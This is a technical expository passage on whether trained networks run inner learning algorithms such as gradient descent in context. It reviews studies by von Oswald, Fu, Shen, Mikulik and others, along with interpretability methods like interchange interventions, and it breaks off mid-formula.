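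The sum that produced the 3 can also be described as memory retrieval. The layer retrieves every stored $y$, gives more weight to examples whose $x$ has a larger product with the query's, and adds up the results. For any set of examples, this weighted retrieval is the same function as a first gradient step from $w=0$, so no experiment on the predictions of a one-layer network could distinguish them.

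The two descriptions give different predictions from the second layer onward. A network that recalled the original values again would add another 3 each time and predict 6, then 9, then 12. The gradient learner corrects errors because it subtracts what it can already predict and recalls only the remaining errors, so it predicts 4.5, then 5.25.

A Bayesian description also fits the first step. If the prior for the slope is a bell curve centred on 0, and the noise in $y$ has five times the variance of that prior, the average slope given the two examples is $10/(5+5)=1$. This match is a coincidence, because with only the first example the Bayesian learner predicts 1 for $x=3$ and the gradient learner predicts 0.6. But over many steps, gradient descent on a suitably penalised squared error approaches the Bayesian answer. Both accounts can be true of the same network, because the Bayesian account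 describes which prediction is best and the gradient-descent account is a proposal about how the network computes it.

### What training finds

The construction only proves that suitable weights exist. To see whether training produces them, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing a new task each time. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on average.

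The trained layer and the gradient step made nearly identical predictions. After a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the trained weights with the constructed weights without losing accuracy. When the inputs were larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for a single application. Once they corrected the step size, its error fell just as it does under repeated gradient steps.

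This is strong evidence about the layer, but a single linear attention layer can't do much else. Its output is always a sum over the examples of products like those above, so training mainly determines what is multiplied and by how much. Another test in the paper is more informative because a two-layer network received each $x$ and $y$ as separate items and had to pair them itself. During training, the first layer began to combine neighbouring items, and shortly afterwards the network's error dropped to that of one gradient step. The network evidently used its first layer to assemble the examples and its second to learn from them.

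von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to how language models train. Their networks received no labelled examples and only had to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence consisted of lists of numbers, $s_1, s_2, \dots$, in which a hidden matrix turned each list into the next. The matrix was new for every sequence, so a network could not do well by memorising one. The proposed inner loss is the error of a linear model $\Phi$ on the transitions seen so far:

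$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

A single linear attention layer again learned to take one gradient step almost exactly. The match was perfect when the researchers also fitted a starting value for $\Phi$, which training had stored in the weights. Six-layer networks were harder to interpret. The researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention unit with 16 and lose almost no performance, so training had found a very orderly solution. But they found the simplified formula too convoluted to match to a known algorithm.

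They therefore trained linear decoders on the activations of each layer. The decoders recovered the correct next item more accurately from deeper layers and after longer contexts, as expected if the network improved its model step by step. Standard softmax transformers gave similar results. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks closely followed those of three and seven steps of an algorithm the researchers had designed by hand. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing.

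These networks' mistakes are further evidence. The networks could learn from an ordinary regression task presented as a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, although they had never trained on one. But they treated every pair of neighbours as an example, including the meaningless pair $y_1, x_2$, and their error rose before it fell. A least-squares learner that used the same false pairs made the same mistake. Adding a trained separator between the real pairs improved the results considerably.

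### Deeper networks outperform gradient descent

In both studies, deeper networks learned faster than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the high-variance directions makes little progress in the others. The networks partly corrected for this by rescaling the inputs from layer to layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that gradient descent with this correction, which they call GD++, closely matched the trained networks. For a five-layer network, they had to fit a step size and a correction strength for each layer, and they could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without losing accuracy.

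Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that such networks are not running gradient descent at all. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. One of them, the iterative Newton method, estimates the inverse of the curvature and improves the estimate at every step. In the example above the curvature is $1^2+2^2=5$, so the estimate $M$ should approach $1/5$:

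$$M\leftarrow 2M-5M^2,\qquad w=10M$$

Starting from $M=0.1$, which gives the same first prediction as gradient descent, the two methods compare as follows:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 3 |
| second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| third | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| fourth | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent needs eight steps to reach the fourth estimate of Newton's method and sixteen to reach the fifth. If each layer of a network matched one Newton step, it would therefore appear to do the work of twice as many gradient steps as the layer before.

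This is roughly what Fu and colleagues observed in a 12-layer transformer trained on regression with 20 inputs. They trained a separate output for each layer, then found how many steps of gradient descent and of Newton's method best matched each layer's prediction. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer added about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some single layers adding hundreds. When half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others, gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations.

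So plain gradient descent, with one step per layer, can't explain this network. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network uses Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, matched the network about as well. They also note that a later study found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method. Whether to call the network's algorithm improved gradient descent or a second-order method is partly a matter of naming. The network improves an estimate from layer to layer, faster than it would with one plain gradient step per layer.

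When Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same tasks, its errors were much larger. It was also more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, as is gradient descent that uses each example once and then discards it. They suggest an LSTM has to learn this way because its memory is limited.

Rabinowitz found that a frozen recurrent network learns all the pieces of a matrix at nearly the same pace, unlike a multi-layer network trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent on a single matrix, which the construction performs, also does this if the inputs vary equally in every direction. Rabinowitz's result is therefore evidence against an inner process that resembles the training of a deep network, but not against inner gradient descent on a linear model.

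Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way of sorting items into two classes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### When training provably reaches a gradient step

For very simple networks, mathematicians can prove what training will produce. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies one linear attention layer that predicts the next item in a sequence. Each item is a list of complex numbers, and each number rotates by its own fixed angle from one item to the next, without changing size. The angles differ between sequences, so the layer has to infer them from the context.

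Zheng and colleagues prove that training produces a network that performs exactly one step of gradient descent if the initial weights have a certain diagonal pattern and the starting numbers come from a suitable distribution, such as independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. In simulations, training from random initial weights led to similar solutions.

The resulting learner is surprisingly poor. With starting numbers from a bell curve, its prediction is on average only one fifth of the correct value, however long the context. The reason is that one fixed step size has to serve every sequence. For a starting number $x$ drawn with variance $\sigma^2$, the layer multiplies the correct answer by about

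$$\frac{x^2}{5\sigma^2}$$

in long sequences, and $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. A larger step would help with small starting numbers but overshoot badly on large ones, and training penalises large errors heavily. If instead every sequence starts with a single non-zero number of fixed size, one step size suits them all and the layer learns the sequence correctly.

This is the best-supported case of inner gradient descent in the literature, because it rests on a proof. A human statistician could still do far better with the same data, so a system can evidently have an identifiable learning algorithm without being good at learning.

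Zheng and colleagues also prove that if every sequence starts with a list of ones, training does not in general lead to plain gradient descent. It does so only if the researchers block changes to certain weights. In their simulations without such blocking, the layer seemed to perform preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient before each step.

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) extend such proofs to several steps. They study a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the best weights for linear regression, each loop performs one preconditioned gradient step, and they prove that training gets close to these weights in the special case where the inputs vary equally in all directions. But they fix most of the weights at zero in advance,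 and the loop forces the network to repeat one operation. Training has to find a good preconditioner, but much of the rest of the algorithm is built into the design.

### Pretrained language models

All of these networks trained on tasks designed to require learning from context, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers had confused two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so for any well-defined task. The construction establishes the first claim but provides little evidence about the second.

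Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the second claim.

- In the constructed matrices almost every entry is zero, over 99.99% in two of them if one scales the construction up to the language model LLaMA. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.
- The constructed step size depends on the number of examples, and it is unclear how a model would obtain that number.
- The weights of another model, GPT-J, kept changing during training while its ability to classify news articles from examples stayed about the same. If gradient descent required one particular setting of the weights, this would be hard to explain.
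- Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. LLaMA's answers changed with the order of the examples in the prompt, by more than they did after training on one example at a time.

The first of these reasons is weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. A network could also represent $x$ and $y$ as mixtures spread over many activations, which would leave few zeros in the matrices without changing the algorithm. The argument from order is better but does not rule out every gradient-based method. In a language model each item can attend only to earlier ones, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* notes that stacking the one-step construction under this restriction produces an unusual, biased form of gradient descent.

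Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning directly by giving the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA up to eight examples from four text-classification tasks, either in the prompt or as training data. They measured the model's accuracy and recorded its ten most probable next words. The two methods produced clearly different predictions. Predictions from two prompts with the same examples in different orders agreed more with each other than with those of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49%, and reaching 65% to 75% took hundreds of examples. Learning from the prompt was more accurate in most comparisons.

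This is good evidence that a prompt doesn't have the same effect as fine-tuning the model on the prompt's contents, and the experiments by Confavreux and colleagues support the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence about von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns a small model implicit in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to cover that possibility by fine-tuning only one matrix in a single layer, but they acknowledge they could not search every part of the network where such a model might be. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their experiments used models from 2023 and earlier. The burden of proof is still on those who think a language model runs gradient descent on its prompt.

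### Identities that hold for any weights

There is a sense in which every prompt changes a transformer's weights, and it requires no assumptions about training. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that one can remove the context and get exactly the same output by changing $W$ instead. If $a$ is the attention layer's output without the context and $a'$ its output with it, the smallest change that works is

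$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

A example with single numbers shows this. Let $W=2$, $a=3$ and $a'=4.5$, so the context raises the product from $2\cdot3=6$ to $2\cdot4.5=9$. The formula gives $\Delta W=2\cdot1.5\cdot3/9=1$, and $(2+1)\cdot3$ is also 9. The network never carries out this weight change, because it gets 9 by multiplying $a'$ by the original $W$.

The formula still holds if the context is gibberish that moves the attention layer's output to $-7$. It also holds in an untrained network with random weights. Because it is true of every network, trained or not, it can't show that training has produced a learning algorithm.

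Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of changes, one for each context item, as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of changes can be written this way. Suppose a bank balance changes by 50, then 20, then $-30$. These are gradient steps of size 1 on the losses $-50w$, $-20w$ and $30w$, since the slope of each loss is minus the change. But the account holder has learned nothing, and each loss was chosen after the change it is supposed to explain. In the regression example, by contrast, the loss is fixed once the examples are known, and it correctly predicts the third layer's result before anyone computes it.

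Dherin and colleagues also ran experiments that could have turned out differently. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit changes to $W$ with those made by fine-tuning on the same examples. Both sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit changes did not stabilize as the context grew.

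Ordinary learning produces weights that serve for every new input, as $w=1$ does after one gradient step in the regression example, whereas $\Delta W$ is different for every query. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single change that would work for many queries. In a one-layer block trained on regression, a change fitted to 100 queries came close to reproducing the context's effect on other queries, so in that network one update could approximately summarise the context.

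### Architecture and optimizer as the same kind of thing

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of hidden gradient descent furthest. It proposes that a network's architecture and the optimizer that trains it are "fundamentally the same concepts", operating on different data and at different speeds. It describes both as associative memories, which store links between keys and values.

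One of their examples is again linear attention, written this time as a recurrent network whose state is a matrix $\mathcal M$. For every new item the layer computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ and updates its state by

$$\mathcal M\leftarrow \mathcal M+v\,k^{\top}$$

This is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss $-\langle \mathcal M k, v\rangle$, which is low when the memory's response to the key points strongly in the direction of the value. Training the layer involves two levels of gradient descent. The inner level changes $\mathcal M$ at every item, and the outer level changes the weights that compute the keys and values. Optimizers can also have levels. Many keep a running total of past gradients, called momentum, which Behrouz and colleagues show is itself a memory updated by gradient descent.

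On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. In-context learning in the usual sense follows directly from having more than one level, so it is no longer a surprising product of training. Behrouz and colleagues have used the idea to design Hope, a model whose parts update at several speeds, and report promising results on continual learning tasks.

The proposal is less helpful for deciding whether training has produced a learning algorithm. Behrouz and colleagues define in-context learning as any adaptation to a context, so the coin predictor qualifies, and so does a linear attention layer with random weights. The loss $-\langle \mathcal M k, v\rangle$ also has no minimum. Repeating the two regression examples would increase this memory's prediction without limit, because the update doesn't subtract the memory's current prediction.

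The proposal does help to separate what the designers supplied from what training added. In linear attention, the designers choose the rule for changing $\mathcal M$. Training determines the keys and values, which can turn simple storage into regression. In von Oswald and colleagues' networks, training made $x$ the key and $y$ the value, set the step size, and, in deeper networks, made later layers work on the error left by earlier ones.

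Some newer architectures have part of the learning algorithm built in, which leaves less for training to find. DeltaNet, for example, has an update that reduces a squared error at every item. von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer" that solves the whole least-squares problem at each step, and a two-layer network containing one outperformed their seven-layer standard transformers. These networks have a learning rule in their activations, but their designers put it there. Hubinger and co-authors reserved the term "mesa-optimizer" for optimizers that training produces.

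## How to show which algorithm a network runs

One program predicts coin flips by keeping running counts of heads and tails. Another stores every flip and recounts them all before each prediction. Both give the same probability after every sequence, but only the first keeps a running summary. To show that a network has a separate update rule, researchers therefore need a standard for saying that it runs one algorithm rather than another with the same outputs.

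Networks with perfect scores can differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track, without error, whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. By the study's threshold, the smallest group of units that carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Groups of different sizes could still carry out the same algorithm, so the result doesn't show that the networks used different algorithms.

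### When one machine simulates another

Mikulik and colleagues took their standard from theoretical computer science. A machine $M$ simulates a machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ and meets two conditions. As before, $g$ gives a machine's next state and $f$ its output:

$$\phi\bigl(g_N(x,s)\bigr)=g_M\bigl(x,\phi(s)\bigr)\qquad\text{(transitions)}$$

$$f_N(x,s)=f_M\bigl(x,\phi(s)\bigr)\qquad\text{(outputs)}$$

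Both conditions must hold for every input $x$ and every state $s$ that $N$ can reach. The first means that updating $N$ and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the state first and then updating $M$. The second means that both machines produce the same output from corresponding states. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

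The two coin programs show why the direction matters.

| Flips | State of the program that stores flips | State of the program that counts | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, tails | HT | (1, 1) | 0.50 |
| heads, tails, heads | HTH | (2, 1) | 0.60 |
| tails, heads, heads | THH | (2, 1) | 0.60 |

Each stored list of flips translates into a pair of counts, and adding a flip to the list corresponds to adding one to a count. The counting program therefore simulates the storing program. The storing program does not simulate the counting program, because the counts (2, 1), for two heads and one tail, would have to translate into both HTH and THH.

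### Trained networks compared with ideal ones

In theory, training should push a network with memory towards the posterior predictive. Mikulik and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known best solution. Ten were prediction tasks, which used coin flips, draws with three possible outcomes, and numbers from normal or exponential distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTMs per task, with layers 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits.

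The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. The bandit comparison used total rewards rather than individual choices, since several policies can be equally good. In the plotted examples, the networks still matched the ideal agents when episodes were extended to 30 steps.

To compare the states, the researchers gave the network and the ideal agent the same inputs. In the bandits, this meant feeding the ideal agent the network's own pulls and rewards. A network's state had 64 or 512 numbers. They reduced it to the few dimensions along which it varied most, keeping as many dimensions as the ideal agent's summary had. They then trained a small neural network to serve as $\phi$ and another for the opposite direction. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed when computed from the translated states.

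Translation from the trained networks to the ideal agents worked well on both measures. Translation in the opposite direction sometimes produced noticeably wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain more information than the task requires, such as the order of the flips, because training doesn't reward discarding it.

### Why untrained networks can pass

However, Mikulik and colleagues report that the state match was often no better for trained networks than for untrained ones with random weights. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large untrained recurrent network will probably reach a different state after each history, so its state preserves the whole history.

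A single number can also store a whole sequence of coin flips. Suppose a machine divides its state by 10 at each flip and then adds 1 for heads or 2 for tails. Starting from 0, the flips heads, tails, heads lead to 1.21, and tails, heads, heads lead to 1.12. The digits record the flips in reverse order. A flexible map can count the ones and twos in either number and recover (2, 1), for two heads and one tail, but the counting then happens in the map, because the machine only stores the flips.

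If a network's states translate well into ideal ones, that may show only that the network has kept the evidence. The output measure separates trained networks from untrained ones, but if the map recovers the right counts, any network that predicts well will also pass that test, including one that stores every flip and recounts. Translating ideal states into network states is the harder test, and there the match was imperfect. The paper gives strong evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence about the update rule. Its plots add some evidence, since the trained networks' states were laid out much like the ideal agents' and the untrained networks' states were not.

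*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to more tasks. It compared ordinary meta-RL agents with agents that also had to predict their next observation and reward from a narrow layer above the recurrent one. On a two-armed bandit, both kinds earned close to the best possible reward. The error in translating ideal states into the narrow layer was 0.054 for ordinary agents and 0.008 for predictive ones. For the recurrent layer, the errors were 0.11 and 0.21, respectively. The predictive agents had therefore formed a compact summary, but only in the narrow layer.

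The predictive agents also did better than the ordinary ones when the task changed. In the task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and sometimes moves, and the agent can accept a small penalty to listen for it. The agents trained with sounds that were right 70% of the time, then faced sounds that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agents averaged −15.9 and the ordinary ones −25.6. The ordinary agents had already done worse on the training version, though, so this isn't a clean case of equal behaviour with different internals.

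### Changing the state instead of reading it

A translation only reads a network's states, so it can pick up information that the network never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing part of a state and checking whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

Suppose a network has seen three heads and a tail and gives heads a probability of 4/6. In another run, it has seen one head and three tails. To test whether certain activations hold the number of heads, an experimenter copies them from the second run into the first. If they do, the network now has counts of one head and one tail, and its prediction should fall to 1/2. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

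An update rule also determines how the state responds to the next piece of evidence, so the experimenter should keep the run going after the swap. The coin predictor could equally well store its current estimate $p$ and the number of flips $n$. For each new flip $x$, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the estimate changes by

$$p\leftarrow p+\frac{x-p}{n+3}$$

After three heads and a tail, $p$ is 0.67 and $n$ is 4, so another tail lowers the prediction to 0.57. If the experimenter first changes $n$ to 1, the prediction stays at 0.67, but the next tail lowers it to 0.50. A test that measured only the output right after the change would miss this effect.

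In trained networks, a variable such as $n$ rarely has units to itself. Researchers therefore apply a map $\phi$ to the activations, swap part of the result, and map everything back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{one part of }\phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of }\phi(h_{\text{base}})\bigr)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the run to be changed and $h_{\text{source}}$ from the run to copy from. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

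*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that has to output "true" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and "false" if only one pair matches. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier experiments had found no groups of individual units that held those two intermediate results. After the activation space was rotated, however, swaps had the effects expected from the algorithm. A rotation only changes the directions along which activations are measured, so the map can do little of the computation itself.

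### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone could inspect a network. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system runs a program whenever its successive states can be paired with the program's, then almost anything runs every program. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program. Interchange interventions test for such relations, so one might expect them to show which algorithm a network runs.

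They don't if the map is unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that one can then match any neural network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
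- the network has enough suitably ordered parts to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each pattern of activations identifies its input, a map can in effect look up the input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and return a pattern that makes the network produce that answer. As with the reservoir effect, the network only has to preserve the input, because the map runs the algorithm.

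The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most flexible maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. They then trained maps on the Pythia language models, using a task about names. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size tested. Sutter and colleagues also found matches in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

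Maps limited to rotations and reflections gave more plausible results. For the largest model (410 million parameters), the score of such a map rose roughly as the model's own ability did, and became nearly perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. These maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

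When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues make this kind of failure central to their answer. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm under even a very contrived map, but they deny that every such match explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in cases nobody used to fit the map. For example, if a child really compares the two pairs as described above, the child should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows.

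When asking whether a network contains a second learner, it seems right to require details of the map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. Without them, the claim that a network implements gradient descent means little. The linear decoders and shared weights in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments are valuable partly because they left little freedom in choosing the map.

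### Limits on the map are not enough

Even a linear map can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one activation that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but affects nothing. A second activation determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the first activation is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", the second is −1 for both, and a negative value of the second produces "is".

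An experimenter now replaces the man's sum, −4, with the woman's, 2, and leaves the difference between the two numbers alone. Raising the sum by 6 this way means adding 3 to both numbers, which gives 0 and 2. The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". The model never uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does, because the map has connected an activation that carries information to a different one that steers the output.

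The researchers used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a network that runs an algorithm must match it under intervention, but that a match alone doesn't prove the network runs the algorithm.

The kind of intervention can also change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero led to conclusions that completely conflicted with those from replacing the same neurons' activations with activations from other inputs. A neuron may hardly ever be at zero in normal use, in which case the network's response to zeroing it is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

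### Several explanations for one network

Even when researchers limit the map and choose sensible interventions, they may find several algorithms that pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

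Researchers studying a network that computes XOR first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85, and they could read each one as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map the variables in each onto parts of the network. To test a mapping, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output matched what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. They found 159 mappings that matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

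As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping to an algorithm. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

For some purposes, the problem is easier than these counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but someone who only wants to know the update rule can ignore the location. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found many circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but also found that such circuits can perform identical functions.

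Rival algorithms that compute the same function are a harder problem. One can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate results differ, yet a network might pass the test for both. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. It may also matter little for the criterion of a separate update rule. If three descriptions of a network's inner adaptation pass every test, and none of them is the outer learner's rule, researchers can conclude that the inner and outer rules differ without choosing among the three.

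### Histories on which the candidates disagree

Researchers can often rule out candidate algorithms without examining the network's internals, by finding inputs for which the candidates predict different outputs. For example, a network playing a two-armed bandit might follow one of three simple rules. The first counts each arm's wins and losses and picks the arm with the higher share of wins. The second is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of one half, so each pull moves the arm's value, initially 0.5, halfway towards 1 after a win or 0 after a loss. The third picks whichever arm won most recently.

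| History, in order | Counting | Moving halfway | Last winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins twice, B loses | A | A | A |
| A wins four times, B loses, B wins | A | A | B |
| A wins six times, A loses twice, B loses, B wins | A | B | B |

The first history doesn't distinguish the rules. In the second, A has won four out of four and B one out of two, so counting favours A, but B won last. In the third, A has the better record, at six out of eight, but its two recent losses have pulled its halfway value down to 0.25, while B's is 0.63. An agent that picks A, A and B on the three histories behaves like the second rule.

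The experimenter has to supply these histories, because an agent that always repeats the last winner would never have tried B after A's first win, and so would not produce the second history on its own. Mikulik and colleagues' method of feeding one agent's pulls to another allows this. As with Chen and colleagues' sorted bandit records, though, a network may respond oddly to a history unlike any in its training.

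Experimenters can also test the same candidates by changing the network's activations. In the second history, suppose the experimenter replaces the activations thought to hold A's record with those from a run in which A lost all four pulls. A network that counts should switch to B. If it stays with A, either it doesn't count or the experimenter has chosen the wrong activations, and only further swaps can distinguish between these explanations.

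No finite set of histories can rule out every alternative to counting, since one can always write a rule that agrees with counting on every history tested so far and differs on the next. But such a rule needs a list of exceptions, and there is no reason to expect its next prediction to be right. Counting makes a definite prediction for every history, including ones much longer than any in training, so an experimenter has many chances to prove it wrong.

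## Recognising a familiar task or learning a new one

GPT-3 could do sums after a few worked examples in its prompt, and in 2020 some readers saw this as learning. The blogger nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 was probably not learning arithmetic from the examples, because its training text already contained plenty of arithmetic. The examples more likely helped GPT-3 recognise that the task was arithmetic.

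In task recognition, also called task location, the model uses the context to identify a task that its weights already store. In task learning, the context supplies an input-output rule that the weights don't store. Both processes can improve accuracy with frozen weights, and both can follow an update rule unlike gradient descent. But a system that only recognises tasks should fail on a task it has never stored, however many examples it gets.

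### Weather that gets harder to forecast

Abram Demski used a series of imaginary weather examples to show how gradually recognising a familiar task turns into learning a new one. The first example has a fixed regularity, and the weather becomes more variable in each one after that.

| Weather | What a good forecast depends on |
|---|---|
| Rainy days always come in pairs | whether today is the first of a pair |
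| Each day tends to repeat the one before | today's weather |
| The longer it has rained, the likelier more rain becomes | the length of the wet spell |
| The pattern itself drifts, from alternation to long spells to rain-rain-sun | which pattern holds at the moment |

If rainy days come in pairs, nobody would say that a forecaster learns anything from them. If each day tends to repeat the last, one rainy day makes the forecaster expect more rain, which Demski jokingly called one-shot learning. If long spells tend to continue, its forecasts for a wet spell keep improving with every rainy day. If the patterns change over time, the forecaster starts to look like a general-purpose learning algorithm. In all four cases, it estimates the probability of rain from the weather so far.

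Demski suspected that, with enough variety in training, a general way of adapting might be easier to learn than a separate response to each pattern. Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for systems that had learned such a general method, as opposed to very good conditional models, and had no idea whether the recurrent agents of 2016 qualified.

One could test a forecaster trained on cycles of up to five days by giving it a seven-day cycle. If it relies on a list of known cycles, its forecasts will stay poor for as long as the new pattern continues. If it looks for repetition of any length, its forecasts should improve once the cycle has repeated.

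### A fair coin among biased ones

The two-coin predictor precisely illustrates the difference between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one. It allows only for coins that land heads 80% or 20% of the time, so it predicts well for either kind but, as described earlier, goes wrong on a fair coin.

Its forecast is 0.5 when heads and tails are level, 0.76 when heads leads by two, and just under 0.80 when heads leads by four. After 100 flips of a fair coin, one side leads by four or more about three times in four. The forecast is therefore usually close to 0.8 or 0.2, and it moves from one to the other when the lead changes sides. With a uniform prior, the predictor's forecast gradually approaches 0.5.

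The table gives the average total loss, in bits, beyond that of a predictor given the coin's true bias.

| Prior | 80% coin, 100 flips | 80% coin, 1,000 flips | Fair coin, 100 flips | Fair coin, 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25 | 298 |
| Uniform | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Both predictors condition by Bayes' rule, but only the one with the uniform prior can learn the fair coin. The two-coin predictor loses about 0.3 bits per flip on that coin indefinitely. It does better on a coin from the bag because it only has to identify which of the two coins is being flipped. If training uses only those two coins, the outer learner's objective does not favour the broader predictor. It is therefore a bit surprising that networks trained on a limited set of tasks often acquire a broader one.

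### How many training tasks it takes

To test whether a network recognises familiar tasks or learns new ones, researchers define a wide range of tasks, train the network on a limited number drawn from it, and test it on new draws. In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues described a network that memorises when it has few training tasks, identifies which training task it is facing when it has more, and learns new tasks when it has more still. In linear regression, Raventós and colleagues found that the shift to a broader prior came at a threshold number of training tasks. Above that threshold, networks behaved like ridge regression, the penalised least-squares method that is ideal for the whole range of tasks.

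Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated such experiments in three settings. The simplest is a version of the coin problem, in which a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. The network trains on a fixed set of $D$ urns, chosen at random from all possible mixtures. The memorising predictor $M$ averages over those urns, weighting each by its posterior probability. The generalising predictor $G$ counts the balls of each type and adds a small constant to each count, as the uniform-prior coin predictor does.

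Wurgaft and colleagues measured where a network $h$ falls between the two:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

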